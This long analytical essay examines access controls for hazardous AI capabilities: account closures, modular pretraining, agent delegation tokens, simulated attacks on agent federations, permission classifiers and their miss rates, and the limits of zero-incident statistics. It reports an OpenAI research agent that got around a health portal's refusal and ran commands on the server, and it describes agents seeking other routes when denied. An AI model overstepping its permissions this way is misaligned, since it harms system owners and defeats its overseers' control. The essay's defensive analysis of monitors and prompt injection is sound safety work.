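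Individual researchers had similar worries about their data. In late October, OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it would use sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen its safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing data. Security researchers objected that they might be helping to train a competitor. Fouad Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. That distinction is reasonable, but the original notice didn't make it clear. People will share less with a monitored tool if they can't tell what else the developer will do with the record.

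### Complaints about closed accounts

Closing an account is the harshest response a developer has, and mistakes are easy to make when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. If its review flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 legitimate users. If the developer closed every flagged account, about eleven in twelve closures would be mistakes, even though the review misjudged very few users overall.

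The Russian-language report *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* ("ChatGPT users complain of sudden account blocks without warning") describes complaints from November 2026. One user, who had a $200-a-month subscription, wrote on OpenAI's developer forum on 7 November that OpenAI had deactivated his account without notice. He suspected that he had triggered this by using a VPN, which hides a user's location, to connect through servers in several countries. Another user said that OpenAI had linked his account to one it had closed earlier, and had rejected his appeal in about an hour. A third, who said he had paid for ChatGPT for about four years, reported that OpenAI had rejected one appeal within a few minutes and another in about a minute. Users also lost their conversations and notes.

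These complaints come from the users themselves, and some may have left out a good reason for the closure. OpenAI's published grounds for closing an account include breaking its usage rules, evading safeguards, sharing accounts, suspicious activity and problems with identity checks. When the report appeared, the company had not explained the wave of complaints or said how many people were affected. Claude users had made similar complaints about closures and VPNs in October.

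An appeal rejected within a minute suggests that software handled it or that a person barely looked at it. Either way, an appeal that relies on the same evidence as the original decision is unlikely to correct a mistake. The problem is worse in security work because researchers often use VPNs for legitimate reasons, and their ordinary requests can resemble an attacker's.

A developer could have software switch off the restricted capability as soon as it detects signs of serious misuse, while leaving the user's conversations and the ordinary model available. A reviewer would then read the user's explanation and decide whether to close the account. Innocent users would lose less while they waited, and attackers would still lose the capability they wanted. OpenAI already handles individual blocked requests more flexibly than failed identity checks. As of November, approved Daybreak users could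 ask support staff to look into a defensive request that a safeguard had unexpectedly blocked.

### Building the restriction into the model

Classifiers restrict access to a model's dangerous abilities without removing them, so anyone who gets past the classifiers can use those abilities. A developer could avoid this by training a separate model for each group of customers and leaving the sensitive material out of some models' training data, but training a frontier model several times costs far too much. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, proposed a cheaper method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which produces the equivalent of several models in one training run.

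A language model consists of many layers, and GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training then works as follows:

1. When the model trains on ordinary text, the shared part of the network learns from it. The system sometimes turns on a random module as well, so that the shared part learns to work with or without it.
2. When the model trains on text about a sensitive subject, such as virology, the system turns on the virology module, which always learns from the text. The shared part learns from it only some of the time.
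3. After training, the developer chooses which modules to turn on for each customer.

The output of a layer is then the sum

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

where x is the layer's input, E₁ is the shared part, and each other E is a module. Each m is 1 if the customer may use that module and 0 if not. The model would normally store most of what it learns about virology in the virology module, so turning the module off removes much of the knowledge.

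The researchers scored each version by how much training an ordinary model needed to predict text equally well. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the version predicts text about as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a first test, they trained a model with 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on children's stories. GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics whose modules were on. On one topic whose module was off, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen stories on that topic.

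A score of 0.61 is well above zero. Stories on different topics share most of their language, so even a model that was not trained on stories about deadlines can predict one fairly well. Turning off a module can at best match the effect of leaving the subject out of training, and a model can still learn some of any subject from related ones.

A more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as separately trained models. It did far better than them when the researchers labelled only part of the sensitive text, which matters because no developer could label everything in a frontier model's training data. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further on a small sample. This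 was much less effective against GRAM than against methods that try to erase knowledge after training. For five combinations of abilities, GRAM took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models.

The researchers then compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models showed a wider gap on removed subjects between ordinary training and training without the material, and GRAM continued to match the models trained without it. This is encouraging, but 5 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026.

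There are other reasons for caution. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, and predicting security research papers is very different from writing an exploit. Much of a model's hacking skill may come from its general ability to read and write code, which no developer would want to put in a restricted module. The attempt to restore the missing knowledge also used only about half a million tokens (word fragments). The researchers expected an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of that knowledge, as would also be possible with a model that had never seen the material.

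If the method works on frontier models, an attacker would gain much less from jailbreaking the public version, and the developer could make its classifiers less strict for ordinary programmers. The method would not stop an approved customer from misusing a module, so the developer would still have to decide who gets the cybersecurity module and monitor what they do with it.

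## When the one asking for access is a software agent

The security researcher in the earlier example typed her own requests. She could instead give the whole job to an agent, a program in which a model plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI may then know who she is but little about the agent using her access.

One approved person can start thousands of agents, and an agent can pass work to other agents that she has never heard of. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, gives further reasons why agents fit badly into systems built for people. An agent has no face or fingerprint, and anyone with a copy of its files and keys can run an identical one. Many agents keep no memory between tasks. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so knowing which program is running isn't enough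 to predict what it will do next.

Organisations often make this worse by giving agents credentials meant for something else. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If fifty agents share one key, the developer sees one customer making all the requests. It can't tell which agent sent a suspicious request, and it can stop that agent only by cutting off all fifty.

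"The agent's identity" can also mean its model, its instructions and tools, the copy now running, or the authority a person has given it. Checking one of these provides little information about the others. For example, an attacker can rewrite an agent's instructions without changing its model or keys.

### Lending a person's authority to an agent

The simplest way to give an agent access is to hand it the researcher's own access token, the piece of signed data that a service accepts as proof of permission. The service then can't tell her actions from the agent's. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, took up the problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The foundation's proposed "on-behalf-of" method gives the agent a token of its own. Combined with other mechanisms that Otsuka and colleagues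 describe, it would work roughly like this:

1. The researcher signs in and approves a task, such as testing her employer's practice server until six o'clock.
2. Software on the host machine checks which program is asking for a credential and where it runs, then issues one to the agent. Another program on the same machine can't simply claim to be the agent.
3. The agent sends its credential and the researcher's token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token that names both of them in separate fields.
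4. The new token covers only this task and expires soon afterwards.
5. Each time the agent uses the token, it signs the details of the request, the time and a random number with its private key. The receiving service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token.
6. The service logs the action under both names, so an investigator can trace it back to the researcher.

The fifth step protects against token theft the way a security key does, because a copied token is useless without the private key. Some systems go further and keep the real credentials in a vault. The agent gets only a reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or issues a token for that one call.

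An AI developer could use the same method for a restricted capability, for instance by giving one agent reduced refusals for two hours. If the agent then acted suspiciously, the developer could cancel its token without affecting the researcher's account. Limiting how many tokens she could hold at once would also prevent one approval from covering a thousand agents.

An agent may need further permission long after the researcher has gone home. One existing standard lets the agent request it through her identity provider, which sends a prompt to her phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents working at machine speed. Someone with a hundred agents would also probably stop reading the prompts.

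Chains of agents are harder. Suppose the researcher's agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. Each step should narrow the permissions or leave them the same, and never widen them:

researcher's permissions ⊇ first agent's ⊇ second agent's ⊇ third agent's

To enforce this, a service at the end of the chain needs a token that records every step and a way to interpret permissions that other organisations may have described in different terms. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for this as of April 2026. In one of the most complete drafts they reviewed, the security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

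The gap matters for programmes such as Daybreak. Despite OpenAI's ban on sharing access, an approved customer's agent could answer a question from another company's agent and pass on a working exploit without any person deciding to share anything. OpenAI would see only a valid request from an approved customer. Until services can verify the whole chain, a cautious developer could limit reduced refusals to the first agent and require separate approval for any other. That would slow some honest teams that split work among several agents.

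Even a complete chain wouldn't prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. If the agent follows them, it uses valid permissions for the attacker's purpose, and every check in the list above still passes.

### Five checks in a simulated federation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much protection such checks give when agents from different organisations work together. Their system applies five:

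- **Identity:** the agent must sign its request with its own key.
- **Trust:** its certificate must come from an organisation that the receiver accepts, and must be neither expired nor revoked.
- **Attestation:** the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) must match an approved version.
- **Policy:** each time an agent reads or writes a database, the software checks whether the rules allow that action.
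- **Accountability:** a signed log records each allowed action. Every entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain.

The first four can block a request, while the fifth only records and flags. The researchers simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for university jobs such as admissions and financial aid, but the attacks involved only two of these organisations. They ran 14 kinds of attack, generally in 75 trials each (five wordings, each tried three times on five models). A panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped each attack. The table shows the share stopped for eight of the 14 kinds.

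| Attack | No checks | All four blocking checks | Check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Certificate from an authority the receiver doesn't accept | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Model secretly replaced | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| System prompt altered | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Old request sent again | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
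| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
| Private data from two offices combined | 31% | 32% | Accountability (flags only) |

Across all 14 attacks, the average rose from 43% with no checks to 49% with identity, then to 61%, 76% and 84% as the researchers added trust, attestation and policy in turn. They tested three of the attacks only without checks and at the step that should stop them, and inferred the other values. For the 11 attacks tested at every step, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them, and the checks took under a thousandth of a second per request.

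The figures with no checks are above zero because the models sometimes refused on their own, but this protection was unreliable. Two of the five models never resisted the prompt injection, and another resisted it 93% of the time. The checks on keys, certificates and configurations gave nearly the same result with every model, which is a good reason to put them in ordinary code outside the model.

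The 84% figure is much less useful because it depends on which attacks the researchers included. A program that checks expiry dates will stop an expired certificate, and including a few more attacks like that would have raised the average. The rate was 100% for eight of the 14 attacks. It averaged about 63% for the other six, and a real attacker would choose from those.

A real attacker would also adapt, whereas the simulated ones used five fixed wordings and didn't change tactics after a refusal. All the organisations ran inside a single program, so the simulation couldn't include interference with the network between them. The system also relied on the agent's host machine to report which model and prompt it was running, so a dishonest customer could fake that report, just as they could fake a laptop's.

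The attack that combined data from two offices has no obvious technical fix. A legitimate task can involve the same two requests, so any rule that blocked the attack would block the task too. Nguyen and Husain flag the attack for a person to review later.

### Tools that change after approval

An agent's abilities depend heavily on its tools, which can change from one hour to the next. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. In the systems Zhou examined, the agent's certificate would stay valid even though it could now send data to the outside world, which nobody had approved it to do.

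Zhou's remedy puts a hash of the full set of tools in the certificate. At each request for access, software computes the hash again and compares the two:

allow access only if H(tools now) = H(tools when certified)

If anyone adds, removes or alters a tool, the hashes differ and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set. Ordinary conversation doesn't change the hash, so a user can give the agent new tasks freely.

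The hash covers the code of an open-source tool, but only the public description of a closed-source one, such as its name, version and request format. A supplier could change what a closed-source tool does without changing the description, and the hash would still match. It would also match if an attacker took over the remote server running a legitimate tool.

Replacing the model is another way to change an agent. Zhou proposes detecting this by rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the answers. In tests on three small open models with hidden backdoors, the method caught at least 90% of the altered versions in every configuration. But it works only if the genuine model gives similar answers each time. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 on average, while those of Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Kimi's average is only slightly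 above 0.146, the best cut-off for telling models apart, so the check would probably reject many genuine runs of Kimi.

Zhou notes that the tests of most attacks, including the added browser, show that the algorithm works as designed but not that it resists real attackers. The work of approving new tools may be the bigger obstacle. Security researchers and their agents write small tools all the time, and if every new script cancels the agent's access, someone has to keep approving them. A developer could reduce this work by running new scripts in a closed test environment and asking for approval only when a tool can reach something outside it.

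### Letting a classifier answer the prompts

Coding agents already put this kind of burden on people, and software has begun to take it over. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

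In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Claude Code still allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, without a check. For riskier actions, a fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the content of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

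When one agent passes work to another, the classifier checks the handoff too. Without that check, the second agent's classifier would treat the first agent's instructions as the user's, and any task would look authorised. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together.

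| Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions by staff members' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. A developer guarding a more dangerous capability could use only the first stage and accept that it would block about one harmless action in twelve. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

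In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. Software that decides whether a tester has permission to attack a server would have to make the same kind of judgement, usually with less evidence about what the owner said.

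### Whether a tired human is a fair comparison

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six did the tester block one that the classifier had allowed. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

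Independent studies suggest that this carelessness is common. In the survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Reviewers might approve more because the code has improved, but the pattern of their comments suggests that habit is the more likely reason.

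Still, an 89% catch rate against 13.6% doesn't show that software judges better than people, partly because the prompts people see may tell them very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever code the file contains. It also found that users' review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it studied, and that in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

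People review requests more carefully when the decision is worth their attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they were reading the plans, though it doesn't prove the rejections were right, since users may have wanted a different plan. *Options, Not Clicks* also tested a prompt that offered permissions with specific limits. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this prompt as with the usual one.

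The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in a practice environment, not on their own projects. Developers might take more care with their own code, although the 97% approval rate gives little reason for optimism. Anthropic's comparison used real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, and a model did the grading.

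Outside testers found that the classifier could withstand some deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the result is probably due mostly to the models themselves.

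The evidence is good enough to justify replacing the prompts that people were ignoring. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. But Anthropic wrote that the change is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

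A reviewer who considers an application for Red Team Access has documents, can call a reference and may have two weeks, unlike someone facing the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. Showing that a program does better than a person who approves prompts out of habit therefore doesn't show that it does better than her. But if most applicants are honest and a developer pushes its reviewers to clear hundreds of files a day, they may start to approve out of habit too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing for this by slipping harmless but plainly wrong proposals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. An AI developer could do this with invented applications to learn whether its reviewers' catch rate is closer to 14% or to 90%.

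### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending for the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released by the Australian government. They show that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

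When an Australian health portal refused an OpenAI agent's request, the agent found a way around the refusal, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI told the government by email that the agent, without an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

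OpenAI had built the model, chosen the task and run this agent internally, so the agent could have passed an identity check, a hardware key check and an attestation of the model. It lacked safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, so the case is weak evidence about how often a Daybreak customer's agent would exceed its permission. But it shows that an agent can do so even when its operator is trustworthy and has an innocent purpose.

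Coding agents do this in smaller ways. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use but did more than anyone had asked. According to the study, agents are also designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. Looking for another route is useful when a download fails but dangerous when a server has refused access.

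Delegation tokens would not have helped on the portal, because a token limits an agent only where a service requires one, and this agent had found a way to give the server instructions without signing in. Such limits restrain an agent less the better it is at hacking, which is the capability that Daybreak restricts.

The log did lead back to OpenAI, but slowly. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the Australian agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon. A person or program watching the agent at the time could have stopped it after the first refusal.

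A network block like the one AWS uses for its penetration tester might not have stopped the breach either, because the agent's job was to research public spending, and a portal that publishes Medicare statistics is an obvious site to allow. To prevent the break-in, a control would have had to tell a request for a published table apart from an instruction to the server, even though both came through the same public page.

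## What a record without known misuse proves

The Medicare break-in went undetected for weeks, and during that time the agent's record looked clean. Developers will probably rely on similar records when they argue for more automation. A company might report that its software approved thousands of people over a year with no known misuse, and conclude that the software can safely approve many more. Such a record is evidence, but its strength depends on how many users it covers and how much of any misuse the company would have noticed.

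### The arithmetic of zero incidents

Suppose that each approved user has the same chance p of misusing a restricted capability within a year, and that users act independently. The chance that none of n users does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean year would be very unlikely, so a clean year is a reason to reject large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject solves

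(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read or report complication rates of zero. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

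Surgeons usually find out when a patient dies, but a developer may never find out that a user has misused its model. If the developer detects only a share d of incidents, the chance that a given user causes a detected incident is pd, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

Suppose a developer has had 10,000 approved users for a year, has detected no misuse, and would have detected half of any that occurred. The 95% upper bound on the rate of misuse is then 3/(10,000 × 0.5), or 6 in 10,000 users a year. If the developer then admits a million users, the record is still consistent with up to 600 misusers a year.

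The 600 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The year without known misuse also rules out high rates of misuse. If 1% of the 10,000 users had misused the model, the developer would have expected to detect about 50 of them, and the chance of detecting none would be almost zero.

The table gives the bound for records of different sizes, as misusers per 10,000 users a year.

| Users with a clean year | All misuse detected | Half detected | A tenth detected |
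|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 |

The developer can't calculate d from its own records, because they leave out the incidents it missed. It could estimate d by having testers stage attacks from approved accounts. If its monitoring caught 10 of 20 staged attacks, d could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound in the example rises from 6 to 11 in 10,000. Skilled attackers are also harder to catch than average ones, so a single value of d will overstate the chance of catching the people who could do the most damage.

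The rule of three is also a poor way to compare two methods of approval. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use it for comparisons can end up with incoherent assessments. Suppose reviewers have approved 200 users and a program has approved 10,000, both without a known incident. The bounds are 1.5% and 0.03%, so the program looks 50 times safer. But that difference comes entirely from the number of users, and the reviewers may have been at least as careful.

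### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a test without failures could show about such a requirement. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

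t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Engineers would therefore have to see a billion hours (more than 100,000 years) without failure to have an even chance of another billion without failure.

By the same formula, after one clean year with 10,000 users, the developer has only about a 1% chance (10,000/1,010,000) of detecting no misuse among a million users the next year. This assumes that the developer knows nothing else about its users. If it has good reason to think misuse is extremely rare, it can expect better odds, but then much of its confidence comes from that reason and not from the clean year. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. The engineers essentially have to believe they have that chance before they start testing.

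Such a belief can have a sound basis. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with experience of similar products, good development methods and mathematical proofs would help, but not enough to support the most demanding claims. For access control, a developer might cite tests of how well its identity check detects forged documents, or evidence that a tier gives an attacker very little.

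Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement didn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical.

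They found one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. In their example, a system with ten inputs a second needed more than a million years of testing, while one with a single input a day needed about 16 months. A program that approves applicants is closer to the second, since a developer could run a year's worth of invented applications through it in an afternoon. That would help measure its false acceptance rate, but the developer would have no quick way to learn what real users will do over a year.

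The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the cars' actual death rate to within 20%, if it was about the same as the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

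Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to draw conclusions about them. Similarly, an AI developer could learn fairly quickly whether approved users often share accounts, but still know almost nothing about the chance that one of them attacks a power grid.

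Kalra and Paddock had a human rate to compare the cars with, but AI developers haven't published one for their reviewers. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that even the human driving rate is hard to pin down and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. An AI developer could make its software look good by comparing the individuals it admits to a low-risk tier with the organisations human reviewers admit to a high-risk one. Koopman called the car study dated for such reasons. Ladkin (2025) replied on the same list that the study's calculations still held and led to the same conclusion as the two papers from 1993. Koopman and Ladkin both seem right, since Koopman's concerns are mostly further reasons to doubt a clean record.

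In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether a test would recognise a failure. That is the problem of estimating d, which more data from the same monitoring system doesn't solve. They also wrote that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, rejecting the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

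### Attackers don't behave like software faults

All these calculations depend on future failures resembling past ones. A fault in a flight computer causes trouble whenever the wrong input happens to arrive, but an attacker can choose when to act. He could get approved, behave well for a year, and misuse the model on the day a serious flaw appears in software that his target uses. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time takes even more testing to estimate than a constant one. If the rate depends on an attacker's plans, even a very long record without known misuse may not reveal it.

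Attackers also learn from their failures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its Claude models, describes a company that tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning by sending over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company built a larger attack from the ones that worked. The safeguard would have looked very reliable if judged by the share of the first requests it stopped, but that share was little help in predicting how it would do against the larger attack.

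The users in a record may not be independent either. Anthropic reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and switched to another when Anthropic banned the first, and that Alibaba's rival Moonshot used 5,380. A group that controls thousands of accounts can start misusing all of them at once. Those accounts were for generally available models, and an identity check would make it much harder to open so many. But a developer should still count separate people or groups, not accounts, when it calculates n.

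Early users are usually the most trustworthy. Anthropic picked Project Glasswing's first members itself, so the good behaviour of Apple and the Linux Foundation is weak evidence about strangers who apply through a web form. If later applicants were ten times as likely to misuse the model as the first 10,000 users, the 600 possible misusers would become 6,000. Later users can be riskier even if the rules for granting access never change, because attackers need time to learn which applications succeed.

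Undetected misuse also looks like good behaviour in the record. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview had been using it for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access". That wording suggests Anthropic hadn't found the group by itself. A spy who took as much care to look harmless could have left an equally clean record.

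Even misuse that the developer eventually detects can take time to surface. In one of Anthropic's September cases, criminals stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer should therefore leave out the most recent period when it calculates n. If misuse usually took three months to surface, a year with 10,000 users would provide only about 7,500 useful years of experience, and the bound would rise from 6 to 8 in 10,000. With a 30-day retention period like Anthropic's, the data needed to look further back may no longer exist.

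A good record outside the programme isn't conclusive either. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had broken into and tried to extort. A human reviewer or an automated check could easily count such payments in an applicant's favour.

### When the model changes

In 2026 developers released new models every few months, so a year's record usually covered several of them. Koopman argues that every software update to a self-driving car could invalidate earlier experience. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about new products from an established process. Engineers couldn't measure how similar two pieces of software were, so they couldn't say how much of one product's record applied to the next.

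Even if the products were similar, a few successes would prove little. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A developer that had released four restricted models without a serious incident would have an estimated 5 in 6 chance of another success. A 1 in 6 chance of a serious incident is a large risk for a model that can attack a power grid. Littlewood and Strigini thought the assumptions behind this kind of estimate were probably optimistic, because a new product is likely to differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

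AI models can differ greatly in capability. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model behind Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.8. A user who had no reason to misuse the older model might have a strong reason to misuse the newer one, and could do far more harm with it. A stolen account would also be worth more. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low "but higher than for previous models". It was assessing the danger that the model itself would act against its developer's wishes, but the same caution applies to the danger from users.

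Some of the record still applies when a company releases a better model. An identity check that detects forged passports won't get worse, although attackers may put more effort into their forgeries. Evidence about users' intentions carries over less well, because the temptation to misuse the model has changed. A developer could therefore reuse the identity results for each new model but restart the count of months without known misuse. This would slow the move to automated checks at the top tier, where new models arrive before anyone has much experience with the old ones.

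### What Anthropic's September report supports

Anthropic published its report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including state espionage, fraud and attempts to develop weapons. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was one of illicit distillation, in which a company covertly collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival model.

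This doesn't establish a clean record for Anthropic's most capable models, though a supporter of automated access might cite it as one. The report says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and presents them as the most notable and novel that the company has identified. It doesn't count all detected misuse, so a less interesting case on Fable or Mythos could be missing. The section on hacking does say that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos", but that sentence introduces the case studies and may refer only to them.

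The record for Mythos is short even on the most favourable reading. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview from April, and about 150 more joined in June. By the end of August, their combined use of Mythos-class models came to at most 57 years. If each organisation counts as one user, the upper bound on the rate of misuse is about 5% a year, or 10% if Anthropic would have detected half of any misuse. These organisations were also among the most carefully chosen AI customers in the world, and they were selected by people, not software. Their good behaviour is therefore very weak evidence that software could safely approve the next thousand.

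Fable had far more users than the older models but was available for much less time. It was released in June and then suspended, so the public could use it for only about nine of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers. The fallback to Opus 4.8 also complicates the record, because someone who tried to misuse Fable might have got answers from Opus instead. Anthropic might then count the case against Opus, depending on how it classifies such sessions.

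The distillation cases are better evidence than the absence of other cases because they show what happened when someone tried to get past the safeguards. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models, starting with Fable. Anthropic's safeguards made the attack less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This supports the view that strong safeguards discourage even a well-funded attacker. It also shows that a clean record for one model can mean that the misuse has moved to another.

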